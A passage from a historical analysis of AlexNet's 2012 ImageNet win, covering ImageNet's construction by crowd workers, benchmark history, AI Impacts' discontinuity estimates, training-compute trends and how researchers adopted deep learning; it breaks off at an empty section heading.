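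The corollary goes too far, because networks with only some of the same components had already read cheques and recognised traffic signs. But the experiments do support the idea that the parts depended on each other. Replacing tanh with rectified units made no substantial difference by itself in Karpathy's tiny network, but it made training six times faster in the network for CIFAR-10's colour photographs. Training Karpathy's network on a data-centre graphics processor was slower than on his laptop, because the network was too small to keep the chip busy. According to the AlexNet paper, without random crops the team would have had to use much smaller networks, and without rectified units it could not have experimented with such large ones. A graphics card is useful for a large network, which needs many labelled images, and augmentation or dropout if there are still too few.

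This helps explain how parts that had been available for years could produce a large improvement all at once. Each part offered little benefit on small problems, so someone who judged them separately on such problems in 2005 would have seen little reason for excitement.

Arthur's view that every technology is a combination is a weak defence of AlexNet's originality, because it applies equally to every other technology. How hard the combination was to find matters more, and the evidence suggests that it was within reach by 2011. IDSIA had already combined convolution, max-pooling, backpropagation, distorted images and graphics cards. The Toronto team added dropout, rectified units and a far more varied set of photographs, and Krizhevsky wrote code fast enough to make use of them. That was a considerable feat of engineering, but others could probably have achieved it too, though nobody else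 had when the 2012 contest closed.

### Progress with long gaps

Writers who reject the 2012 story often replace it with "decades of incremental work". That phrase reasonably describes the development of convolutional networks for reading handwriting up to 2003. LeCun's group went from a working postcode reader in 1989 to LeNet-5 in 1998, and its best system that year had an error rate of 0.7% on MNIST. Researchers at Microsoft reduced this to 0.4% in 2003. The computing power available to researchers also grew fairly steadily, and LeCun (2019) writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software have "greatly influenced" progress in the field.

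The dates don't fit the steady climb that the phrase suggests. The record error rate on MNIST stayed close to 0.4% for almost a decade. For forty years, rectified units went largely unused in networks trained by backpropagation, and it took fifteen years for anyone to combine max-pooling with backpropagation. Malik recalls a joke from the 1990s and 2000s that putting "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's chances at NIPS, the field's own conference. Interest fell partly because of competition from other methods. By 1998 a modified support vector machine had reached an error rate of 0.8% on MNIST, the same as LeNet-5 trained with distorted digits, though the support vector machine needed far more arithmetic for each digit.

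A list of AlexNet's ancestors also leaves out the work that led elsewhere. The cheque reader of the 1990s relied on graph transformer networks, a method for comparing different ways of dividing a line of handwriting into characters. AlexNet has no such method. The special chips of the same period did not lead to AlexNet either.

The largest detour was unsupervised pre-training, to which the remaining enthusiasts devoted much of their effort after 2006. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, from 2009, used graphics cards to speed up two such methods, whose training was too slow for large problems. The detour did produce Hinton's speech results of 2009. In the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that they had left out pre-training to keep their experiments simple, though they expected it to help.

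## The people who built the datasets and benchmarks

Most of AlexNet's design came from earlier work, but the 1.2 million labelled photographs used to train it were recent. Fei-Fei Li's group had begun collecting them in 2008. Schwarz (2025), in the Princeton University article *In the hallways of Princeton*, calls data "the missing ingredient" for neural networks. If so, the people who built ImageNet contributed as much to the 2012 result as those who built the network.

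### Categories from WordNet

Before Li arrived at Princeton in January 2007, she had built a collection of about 9,000 images in 101 categories, checking the pictures herself over a few months. According to Understanding AI, she then became obsessed with an estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object, and wanted a dataset on that scale.

The list of categories came from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller had started in 1985. The linguist Christiane Fellbaum, who had the office next door, had worked on it for 20 years. Miller believed that the mind stores words in a network of related meanings. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into synsets and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a working dog, a dog, a carnivore and a mammal.

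Li's team took WordNet's nouns and dropped those that nobody can photograph, such as "truth". Using WordNet spared them the work of sorting out synonyms and double meanings, but it also brought in categories of people, which other researchers later found "highly problematic", as Luccioni and Crawford report in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (2024).

### Candidate images and the 19-year estimate

To find pictures for a category, the team sent its synonyms to Google, Yahoo, Flickr and other search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand or so images per query, so the team created more queries by adding words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translating the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates for an average category.

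Most of the candidates were wrong. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, the slides for a talk, reports that in the 1,180 mammal categories an average of only 26% of candidates showed the right animal. The figure was 80% for bottlenose dolphins and 4% for walruses. People would have to pick out the good ones, and Li's slides estimate how long that would take:

40,000 categories × 10,000 images × 3 checks ÷ 2 images per second = 600,000,000 seconds ≈ 19 years

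One person looking at two pictures a second, day and night, would have needed about 19 years to finish the job. Li concluded that "no graduate students would want to do this project". In Understanding AI's slightly different version, Li planned to hire dozens of undergraduates and calculated that the job would take more than 18 years. Both versions could be right. Nineteen years is about 600 million seconds, or 167,000 hours, and twenty students working ten hours a week would need about 16 years to work that many hours.

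Li and Deng list a second plan, to have software do part of the selection. They objected that a dataset made by machines can only be as good as the best algorithms of its time, and they wanted one that would lead to better algorithms.

### Votes from crowd workers

In the summer of 2008 the ImageNet team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for small payments. The dataset had no images in July 2008, 3 million that December and 11 million by April 2010.

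Workers saw the definition of a category with a set of candidate images and clicked on the images that matched. Some workers didn't read the definitions, which mattered because WordNet includes unusual meanings, such as "keyboard" for a rack for hanging up keys. The team added links to Wikipedia and a short quiz on the definition.

Several people voted on each image, but a fixed number of votes would have been more than easy categories needed and too few for hard ones. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that, for each category, at least ten people voted on a random sample of images. From those votes, a program calculated how likely an image was to be correct given a particular pattern of agreement. The remaining images then collected votes only until they reached a set level of confidence. An image might need five voters to be confirmed as a Burmese cat but far fewer to be confirmed as a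 cat. Understanding AI's figure of three people per image can therefore only be an average.

A separate group of people checked a sample of the mammal and vehicle categories and found that 99.7% of the images were correctly labelled. The contest organisers later checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. These checks tested only whether the named object was in the picture. Other labels might have fitted equally well, a problem the contest addressed by allowing five guesses per image.

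Jia Deng and five co-authors introduced ImageNet in 2009 at a computer vision conference, where it got only a poster. The dataset then had 3.2 million images. The team was aiming for about 50 million, but it eventually reached 14.2 million. They also took a poster to a meeting of vision scientists, where they used disagreements among the workers who labeled the images as psychological data. Workers tended to agree most on everyday categories such as "bird", and less on broader or narrower ones.

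### The number and pay of the workers

In 2010 Li reported that ImageNet had hired more than 25,000 workers. In a 2017 retrospective, Li and Deng put the number at 49,000 workers from 167 countries between 2007 and 2010. That starting year conflicts with Li's earlier slides, which date the team's discovery of Mechanical Turk to 2008.

The workers looked at far more than the 14 million images they kept, because they also had to reject the bad candidates. If they kept 26% of candidates in every category, as they did for mammals, they judged about 55 million pictures. At three votes per picture and two pictures a second, that comes to roughly 23,000 hours, or eleven years of full-time work. The real total was probably higher, since few people could keep up that speed.

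None of these accounts gives the rate of pay. In a footnote to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a sociological history of AI research, Koch and Peterson (2024) write that Mechanical Turk allowed researchers to pay less than the minimum wage. They add that researchers have expressed regret about this, but that no university could have afforded the project otherwise. Georgia Tech lecture slides about a different study, from 2008, show that workers were paid one cent to say whether a picture contained a dog. That rate can't be applied directly to ImageNet, because its workers judged a whole screen of pictures at a time.

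Li herself put the question on a slide in 2010: "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" She answered with a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, and gave the income of a typical Stanford graduate student for comparison. She also presented the hiring of 25,000 people alongside the state of the American economy in 2008 and 2009. The survey bears on whether the workers were desperate, but it doesn't show what ImageNet paid them.

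### The builders besides Li

Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li's first doctoral student, was lead author on the 2009 paper. Kai Li, a Princeton computer systems expert unrelated to her, supported the project when few other senior colleagues did. Wei Dong, Richard Socher, Li-Jia Li and Hao Su also worked on the early dataset, and the company Dolores Labs helped with Mechanical Turk.

A partly different team ran the contest. In her 2010 slides, Li called Alex Berg, then at Columbia University, the "ImageNet Challenge boss". Olga Russakovsky joined as a graduate student after the project moved to Stanford and became the lead author of the organisers' account of the contest. Russakovsky told Schwarz that "prestige comes from building models" and that most people had wondered why collecting a dataset would be intellectually interesting. This attitude may help explain why so few of these names appear in retellings.

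### Benchmarks from the 1960s to PASCAL VOC

The practice of comparing programs on shared data is much older than ImageNet. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, begin their history of it at Bell Labs around 1960, where Highleyman and Kamentsky had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits. They stored the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, which Highleyman offered to post to anyone for the cost of copying and shipping. A method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy on their own data got 19.6% right on Highleyman's. One of those inventors then trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which was probably the first documented use of separate training and test data.

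In the late 1980s DARPA, the American government's defence research agency, made such tests a condition of funding. It had reason to be wary of speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs had compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Koch and Peterson write that Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed a contest in 1985. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate would win the grant, and everyone would share their methods.

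Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. A hidden Markov model from the company BBN narrowly beat a Carnegie Mellon University system that used hand-written rules. A year later, with five more teams invited, the Markov model won clearly. Such models, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", became the standard approach, and Microsoft's deep speech networks of 2011 still relied on them.

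Accounts of benchmarking's origins differ, and not all of them credit Sears. Orr and Kang attribute the system to Wayne, while *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, gives a leading role to Fred Jelinek of IBM.

Computer vision followed with a government test of face recognition in 1993 and PASCAL VOC in 2005. Mark Everingham led PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest with public training images, secret test labels and a workshop at which the best teams explained their methods. The ImageNet contest adopted this format and started in 2010 in partnership with PASCAL VOC. The main change was the increase from 19,737 images to 1,461,406, which was far too many for PASCAL VOC's small group of annotators to label.

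Everingham died in 2012, and that year's PASCAL VOC contest was the last. In 2016 Berg, Deng, Li, Russakovsky and Wei Liu received a prize named after him. Neither Understanding AI nor Schwarz mentions him, although seven years of his contest had gotten vision researchers used to the kind of test that AlexNet won.

### Koch and Peterson's thesis

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking prepared the way for deep learning's takeover. They interviewed 45 people, including the officials behind the government contests, and used archives and 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018.

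In their account, early AI researchers disagreed about what made a theory good. Some wanted it to resemble the brain, others wanted logical rigour, and they had no way to settle the disagreement. Benchmarking replaced these standards with a single one, predictive accuracy. For about 20 years this did not favour any one method, because data and computing power were scarce and several approaches scored about equally well. Researchers could still choose between them based on simplicity or mathematical guarantees.

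Then large datasets and graphics processors arrived, and neural networks gained more from them than rival methods did. The networks were hard to interpret and came with no guarantees, but neither weakness lowers a benchmark score. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the study, calls the relationship between neural networks and benchmarks a "symbiosis". Researchers depend more on scores to judge a network when it is harder to understand.

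The thesis fits Cardon and colleagues' finding that the connectionists won by persuading others to care less about guarantees. By 2012, researchers had been measuring progress by scores for 25 years.

The thesis is less good at explaining why the change came in 2012. Neural networks had already won a benchmark contest on German traffic signs in 2011, but few vision researchers switched to them. Benchmarks had also favoured other methods for most of the preceding 25 years. Koch and Peterson attribute the timing to computing power and to ImageNet, whose scope they call "completely unprecedented" in academic machine learning. That description is too strong, given the size of the Chinese character collection that IDSIA had used.

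Their count of papers is valuable evidence on whether the field converted at once. Publications on deep learning rose steeply from 2013, at venues for language and data mining as well as vision, so the change went far beyond the people who entered the ImageNet contest. The count relies partly on keywords, so part of the rise may come from researchers adopting a fashionable new name. It is also impossible to tell from the timing alone how much of the rise was due to AlexNet and how much to the speech results.

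However, the number of papers on the other methods stayed roughly level while the field grew. This suggests that many researchers kept their old methods and that much of deep learning's growth came from newcomers, a slower and less dramatic change than the mass conversion in the 2012 story.

### How a dataset becomes a benchmark

*Bringing the People Back In* (Hanna, Amironesei and colleagues, 2020) called for histories of how people made machine learning datasets and whose values shaped them. Emily Denton and colleagues then wrote a critical history of ImageNet. As Orr and Kang summarise it, a dataset often becomes a benchmark informally. A team picks a dataset because it is convenient and gets a good result, and later teams must use the same dataset to compare their results with it.

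Few datasets become widely used. Koch, Denton and two others studied five years of papers and found that only eight datasets, including ImageNet, appeared in more than 500 papers each, while most appeared in fewer than ten, according to Communications of the ACM. ImageNet's builders had tried to make it a standard by running a contest, but entries fell in the second year, and Li began to wonder whether the project had failed. ImageNet helped make AlexNet famous, but AlexNet did at least as much for ImageNet's fame.

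Winning a benchmark doesn't guarantee influence either. Orr and Kang's example is the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars in 2006 for film recommendations 10% more accurate than the company's own. The team that won in 2009 had combined 104 algorithms. AlexNet's rivals soon copied it, but Netflix never adopted the winning system, because the extra accuracy wasn't worth the engineering effort. By then, the company could also learn more from what people streamed than from the ratings they gave.

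Raji and colleagues object to treating any such score as a measure of general ability. They compare ImageNet to a museum in a children's book that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. ImageNet's creators described it as the most comprehensive coverage of the image world, but 120 of the 1,000 categories in the 2012 contest were dog breeds. AlexNet's error rate measured how well it named the objects in this selection, which is a narrower ability than seeing.

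### Whether the dataset was the true cause

AlexNet needed a large dataset. "Without the data, you can't get the results," Russakovsky told Schwarz. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had to take steps to limit overfitting even with 1.2 million photographs, so they could hardly have trained the same network from scratch on PASCAL VOC's 20,000.

But every team in the contest had the same photographs, and for two years the winners used support vector machines and made modest progress. In 2010 Li's own group tested four established methods, none of them a neural network, on a far larger set of 9 million images in 10,000 categories. The best accuracy was 6.4%, which was better than the group had expected but far from a breakthrough. One method needed the equivalent of six years on a single processor.

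ImageNet's builders did not foresee how their dataset would succeed. Li and Deng's 2017 retrospective lists "Neural Nets are Cool Again!" first under the heading "Unexpected Outcomes". Li and Deng also acknowledge that few researchers used WordNet's hierarchy, which Li had presented in 2010 as half the purpose of ImageNet. AlexNet ignored the hierarchy and treated the categories as a plain list.

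Deep learning had also succeeded without ImageNet in speech recognition, on traffic signs and in the Merck contest, so ImageNet can't have caused its whole rise. In computer vision, ImageNet was one of several necessary parts, but it probably didn't need to be quite so large. Li and Deng quote a 2017 study which found that performance on vision tasks rises by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in training data. If that also holds below ImageNet's size, a collection a tenth as large would still have produced an improvement, though a smaller one. This pattern suggests that more data brings gradual gains, whereas the phrase "missing ingredient" implies that nothing works until the ingredient arrives.

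### A third hero and 49,000 unnamed workers

Understanding AI's account of three visionaries puts Li beside Hinton and Jensen Huang, which largely just adds a third hero to the story. The article names Deng once, as Li's graduate student, and refers to Fellbaum only as "a Princeton colleague". It doesn't mention Berg or Russakovsky. Schwarz does better, naming Miller, Fellbaum, Kai Li, Deng and Russakovsky, but all five have worked at the university that published her article. She leaves out Berg, who ran the early contests from elsewhere.

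The workers appear in most of these accounts, but only as a group. Schwarz calls them "a small army". Li and Deng credit them in the last line of their list of contributors, below 34 names. A textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), describes their labour as "ghost work", a term coined by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri.

None of these accounts quotes a worker. No article could name all 49,000, but a writer could interview one or two. Koch and Peterson describe their interviewees as officials, academics, company researchers and critics. Everything these accounts report about the labelling, including whether the definitions were clear and the pay acceptable, therefore comes from the employers' side.

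### Memories and dated records

Li published her memoir in 2023, about 15 years after the labelling began, but the figures that can be checked against her 2010 slides hold up well. The memoir's two years of labelling match the image counts on the slides, and its figure of 18 years is close to the slides' 19.

Her statements about other people's views are less reliable. In a 2024 interview she said that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". Yet her 2010 talk listed more than a dozen earlier image datasets. One of them, Tiny Images, had 80 million pictures, though nobody had checked them by hand. She also said in the interview that neural networks, big data and graphics processors had "converged for the first time" in AlexNet, but Microsoft's speech researchers had combined all three a year earlier. Both statements are easier to defend if she meant only computer vision.

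Li also recalls a mentor telling her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". Her memoir is good evidence that she felt isolated, but it is not good evidence of how many colleagues shared the mentor's view. Li's (2013) slides for a talk three months after the workshop in Florence still illustrate large-scale recognition with the 2010 experiments on older methods. Speakers reuse old slides, so this is only a weak sign that AlexNet had not yet changed how she presented the field.

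Koch and Peterson's interviewees described the contests of 1987 more than 30 years later, and people tend to remember their own part best. That may be one reason histories of benchmarking disagree about who started it. The count of papers doesn't depend on memory, so it is stronger evidence for a rapid change after 2012 than any recollection of how sudden it felt.

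## How large the 2012 jump was and when the trend began

Koch and Peterson's count of papers is one of several attempts to measure the change without relying on anyone's memory. Other measurements place only part of the change in 2012. The ImageNet error rate fell much more sharply that year than in earlier years, but the computation used for training probably began to grow faster around 2010, and established researchers changed methods only gradually.

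### AI Impacts' test for a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collects cases of sudden technological progress, in order to judge whether AI might advance in the same way. It measures a discontinuity, or jump in a trend, by how many years early the progress came. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies this method to the best top-5 error of each contest, which was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012:

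Earlier progress: 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 points a year

Progress in 2012: 25.8 − 16.4 = 9.4 points

Years of earlier progress: 9.4 / 2.4 = 3.9

One year had really passed, so AlexNet came about three years early.

But percentage points are a doubtful unit, because going from 50% wrong to 49% is usually much easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with two other measures, the logarithm of the error and its inverse. Extrapolating the logarithm assumes that the error falls by the same proportion each year. The inverse is the number of images a system labels per mistake, which rose from 3.5 to 3.9 and then to 6.1.

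| Measure | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Years of earlier progress | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Images per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The jump is about 3, 4 or 6 years, depending on the measure. AI Impacts considers the second and third measures more plausible than the first, but all three fall short of the ten years it requires for even a "moderate" discontinuity. Using AlexNet's 15.3% error rate, achieved with extra training data, raises the highest figure only to about seven years.

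The ten-year threshold was very hard to reach in 2012. Measured in percentage points, even a perfect score would have come only 25.8 / 2.4 − 1 = 9.75 years early, so no entry could have reached it. AlexNet would have needed an error of about 9.7% on the logarithmic measure, or about 13.3% on the inverse measure. AI Impacts' result rules out a ten-year jump, but it doesn't show that three to six years of progress in one autumn was ordinary.

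Counting in years also makes jumps look larger where earlier progress was slow. By this method, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, came more than 2,000 years early, because messages had previously crossed the ocean at the speed of ships. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years early in energy released per weight of explosive. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of them. It chose areas that seemed likely to contain such jumps, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower.

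### A baseline of two points

The contest had run only twice before AlexNet entered, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". Two results give only one year's change, which isn't enough to tell whether that year was typical. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 26.6% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been ten years ahead of the trend, measured by the inverse of the error rate.

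A difference of that size could easily have come from which teams happened to enter. Russakovsky and colleagues list eleven teams in 2010 but only four in 2011. The test also changed in 2011, when the organisers dropped categories such as "New Zealand beach" because it is hard to draw a box around a beach. Nobody knows how much of that year's 2.4-point improvement came from the new categories.

The 2012 test seems to have been slightly harder than earlier ones, which would make AlexNet's jump look smaller than it was. A single network of AlexNet's design had an error of 17.0% on the 2010 images and 18.2% on the 2012 ones. A Xerox team won in 2011 with an error of 25.8% and got 27.1% in 2012, though some of its members had changed. Without AlexNet, the best error in 2012 would have been 26.2%, slightly worse than the year before, so extrapolating from that year alone would imply that the older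 methods would never have caught up with AlexNet.

Individual teams had made large improvements before. Xerox cut its error from 33.6% to 25.8% between the first two contests. The University of Tokyo went from 44.6% to 36.0% to 26.2%, and its 2012 gain of 9.8 points was slightly larger than the 9.4 points by which AlexNet beat the previous year's winner. But these teams were catching up with others, whereas AlexNet lowered the best error rate.

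The best error rate in the ImageNet contest kept falling quickly after 2012. It fell by 9% of its earlier value in 2011, by 36% in 2012 and by 29% in 2013, when the start-up Clarifai won with 11.7%. In 2014 it almost halved. AI Impacts' method compares AlexNet only with earlier results, so it does not measure this lasting change of pace. AI Impacts does record such changes in its other cases. For example, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The ImageNet error rates look similar, with a moderate jump followed by several years of much faster progress.

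### Training compute before and after 2012

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a system, allows a longer comparison, because researchers can estimate it for systems built for quite different tasks. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. The analysis behind this figure, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows how to estimate AlexNet's share:

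1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations, and the factor of 3 accounts for backpropagation as well as running the network forwards. As a check, OpenAI multiplied the speed of AlexNet's two graphics cards by the training time, assuming the cards did useful work a third of the time. The two estimates differ by less than 10%.

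OpenAI's original chart began with AlexNet, so it could not have shown whether the trend started earlier. In 2019, the company added systems going back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. This is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate. Periods of enthusiasm and disappointment in AI had little effect on the trend. This weakens the claim that neural networks had been dead, since many of the older systems in the chart are neural networks.

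Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022, several times as many as OpenAI had collected. They fitted one line to the logarithm of training compute before a chosen year and another after it.

| Year when the new era begins | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.3 months | 5.6 months |
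| 2012 | 19.6 months | 5.7 months |

The choice of year makes almost no difference. Sevilla and colleagues saw no sudden jump between the two periods either, only a change of slope. AlexNet fits the new trend well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, puts the training compute of a 2010 language model from Johns Hopkins University at 5.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. AlexNet used about nine times as much two years later, less than the factor of about twenty that a doubling time of 5.6 months would give.

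The data can't show whether the faster growth began in 2010 or 2012, because only seven of the systems date from 2010 and 2011. The evidence for the earlier slow growth is also limited to 19 systems from 1952 to 2009. Sevilla and colleagues chose systems partly for their historical importance or number of citations, and such systems may not have used a typical amount of compute.

### The case for 2010

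Sevilla and colleagues therefore used other evidence to choose a starting date. They argue that earlier systems already had most of the features people associate with AlexNet. They cite IDSIA's networks, the early training on graphics processors, the speech laboratories' turn to deep networks, and a 2009 network with about 100 million weights, more than AlexNet had. They also mention the Johns Hopkins language model, which had beaten all competitors on a test of Wall Street Journal text.

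The speech evidence is the strongest because it concerns researchers across a whole field changing their minds. The other points mainly show work that particular teams had done before AlexNet. One of Sevilla and colleagues' examples of an earlier large model, a 2001 face detector by Paul Viola and Michael Jones, was not a neural network.

Sevilla and colleagues write that training large models on graphics processors was "already common" by 2010, while OpenAI describes it as uncommon before 2012. The known examples fit OpenAI's description better, because they come from a few groups, and for years researchers had to explain in each new paper why the idea was worthwhile. Still, the University of Amsterdam trained a support vector machine on a graphics processor for its entry in the 2011 ImageNet contest, the year before AlexNet.

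The year 2010 is a reasonable date for when the necessary methods and hardware were in use together, but a less convincing one for when most researchers adopted them. Sevilla and colleagues themselves call the question "up for reasonable debate".

### Why 5.7 months differs from 3.4

Both studies' figures start in 2012, so the start date doesn't explain why Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months and OpenAI found 3.4. When Sevilla and colleagues used only systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program of December 2017, their data gave 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure.

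The difference comes from a few systems that large companies trained at far greater expense from late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. One estimate put the cost of a successor, AlphaGo Zero, at $35 million. Because these systems all came near the end of OpenAI's period, they made the growth look steeper. Leaving them out lengthened the doubling time for the same years to 4.5 months.

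The trend line for notable systems drops after 2017, from about 10²¹ operations at the end of the earlier period to about 5 × 10¹⁹ at the start of the later one. The doubling time is 3.7 months in the earlier period and 4.5 months in the later one. A single line fitted to both periods gives a longer doubling time, 5.7 months, because it includes the drop between them.

Sevilla and colleagues admit that the same data also fit a single trend that slowed down. They prefer to treat the most compute-intensive systems as a separate trend, partly because Lyzhov argued in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that OpenAI's trend had ended at about the time the company published it. The language model GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas a doubling time of 3.4 months would have meant a several-hundredfold increase.

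According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling about every five and a half months. For the most advanced language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave growth of five times a year in November 2026, a doubling time of 5.2 months. The faster growth that began around 2010 has therefore lasted more than 15 years, and Epoch AI attributes most of it to higher spending.

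### Parameter counts

The number of parameters, or weights, in a model shows even less sign of a break. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* found weak evidence that model size did not jump in any field in 2011 or 2012, though it described its dataset as biased and noisy. Language models did begin to grow faster later, between 2016 and 2018 according to Sevilla and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the parameter counts. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, put the change in 2018 and found steadier growth in vision models.

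The number of weights in a convolutional network, however, is a poor guide to how much computation it does. Most of AlexNet's weights are in its fully connected layers, which use each weight only once per image. Its convolutional layers reuse their filters many times, so they account for roughly nine-tenths of the arithmetic. Vision researchers could therefore increase computation a great deal without adding many weights. The parameter counts are evidence against a sudden growth in size in 2012, but they can't rule out a sudden change in how researchers built or trained their networks.

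### Who entered the contest after AlexNet

Another part of the 2012 story is that the field switched to deep learning at once, and the ImageNet contest offers the most direct support for this. Russakovsky and colleagues provide the figures on teams, and Dotan and Milli confirm that nobody submitted a deep network in the contest's first two years.

| Year | Teams | Teams using deep networks |
|---|---|---|
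| 2010 | 11 | None |
| 2011 | 4 | None |
| 2012 | 6 | 1 |
| 2013 | 24 | The vast majority |
| 2014 | 36 | Almost all |

Copying AlexNet was also fairly easy. Of the 18 teams with a classification score in 2013, nine had a lower error rate than the 16.4% AlexNet had achieved a year earlier. Its success therefore probably didn't depend on some rare skill of Krizhevsky's.

But twenty of the 24 teams in 2013 had not entered in 2012, so most of the change came from newcomers. Of the five teams that AlexNet beat, three returned. Oxford's error fell from 27.0% to 15.2% and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%, which suggests that both had adopted deep networks or added them to their own methods. Tokyo improved only from 26.2% to 24.4%. The other two, from Xerox and the French institute INRIA, don't appear in the 2013 list. The contest is weak evidence about how readily established researchers gave up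 their old methods, because it had so few teams and attracted people who already wanted to try the new one. Cardon and colleagues' comparison of citations doesn't help answer that question, because their timeline ends in 2005.

### How established researchers changed course

Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at the same conferences until 2022. For each researcher and year, a language-processing program compared the titles and abstracts of the new papers with those of the same person's earlier ones. The resulting persistence score ranged from 0 to 100, with a high score meaning that the new work closely resembled the old. Someone who kept working on the same problem but started using deep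 learning would score lower.

They measured a researcher's impact by ranking each paper's citations against other papers from the same conference and year, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their model, in simplified form, was

impact = a · persistence + b · persistence · (1 from 2013, 0 before) + controls

The controls included the researcher's earlier results, the number and standing of their co-authors, and fixed differences between people and between years. The main estimate, b, measures how the value of persistence changed after AlexNet.

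Bao and colleagues estimated b at −0.177. Other things being equal, a researcher whose persistence was ten points higher, meaning they stayed closer to their old work, could therefore expect a citation rank about 1.8 points lower than before 2013. The same researcher published about 0.28 more papers a year. Researchers who had published the most were the slowest to change, perhaps because they had the most output to lose.

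For the 2012 story, the timing of the citation penalty matters more than its average size. From 2013 to 2015, the first three years after AlexNet, researchers who stayed with their earlier subjects did about as well in citations as those who moved. The penalty for staying then grew, and by 2022 a persistence score ten points higher went with a citation rank about 2.8 points lower. Most people did not abandon their expertise. About 60% of the yearly persistence scores after 2012 were between 25 and 50, which Bao and colleagues describe as moderate persistence.

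A persistence score measures any change of research subject, which limits what the study can show about deep learning. A researcher who already worked on neural networks could take part in the shift without changing subject, while another might move between two subjects unrelated to deep learning. Bao and colleagues also took 2013 as the start of the shift, following LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's review, so their results are not independent evidence for that date.

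Bao and colleagues tested several other explanations for the penalty. Interest in a researcher's subject might have declined, but comparing papers only with others on the same topic reduced the penalty by only about a fifth. People leaving could also have affected the result. The number of yearly observations fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013, though part of that fall must come from the study's design, since everyone in the sample had published by 2012 and many people publish at these conferences only once. When the researchers added estimates for those who had left, the penalty became slightly larger.

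The weakest support comes from a comparison of 926 pairs of researchers matched on their records before 2013. The more persistent researchers had citation ranks about one point lower, a gap that could easily be chance. The penalty is therefore fairly small, and persistence may not be its cause, but these careers show little sign of an overnight conversion.

### Where the measurements agree and clash

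The contest scores and the compute figures both support a lasting change in the early 2010s, but they differ on how sudden it was. Dotan and Milli use OpenAI's chart to argue that 2012 marked a drastic shift in the field's reliance on compute. That claim is hard to maintain given Sevilla and colleagues' larger collection, in which the faster growth fits a start in 2010 equally well.

The contest scores and the compute figures can both be right because they cover different things. The compute estimates combine speech, language, games and vision, while the error rate comes from a single contest that no deep network had entered before 2012. Several years of progress elsewhere could therefore have appeared in the ImageNet results all at once. If so, the size of AlexNet's jump partly reflects how long vision researchers had waited to try the method on their hardest benchmark.

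The figures on people conflict for a similar reason. A team can enter a contest with a new method after a few months' work, and a student starting out in 2013 had no earlier research to give up. Bao and colleagues, however, studied people who had been publishing for more than a decade on average when the shift began. Koch and Peterson found that papers on older methods held roughly steady while deep learning grew, which fits both results. The claim that the field converted at once is nearly true of ImageNet entrants but much too strong for researchers who already had careers in machine learning.

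## What researchers expected, and what hindsight does to memory

Established researchers changed course slowly, but that doesn't show what they had expected before October 2012. Most testimony that nobody saw AlexNet coming dates from years later. Slides, papers and blog posts from before the contest or soon after it are scarcer but more trustworthy. They suggest that how surprised people were depended heavily on their field.

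### Statements from before the contest

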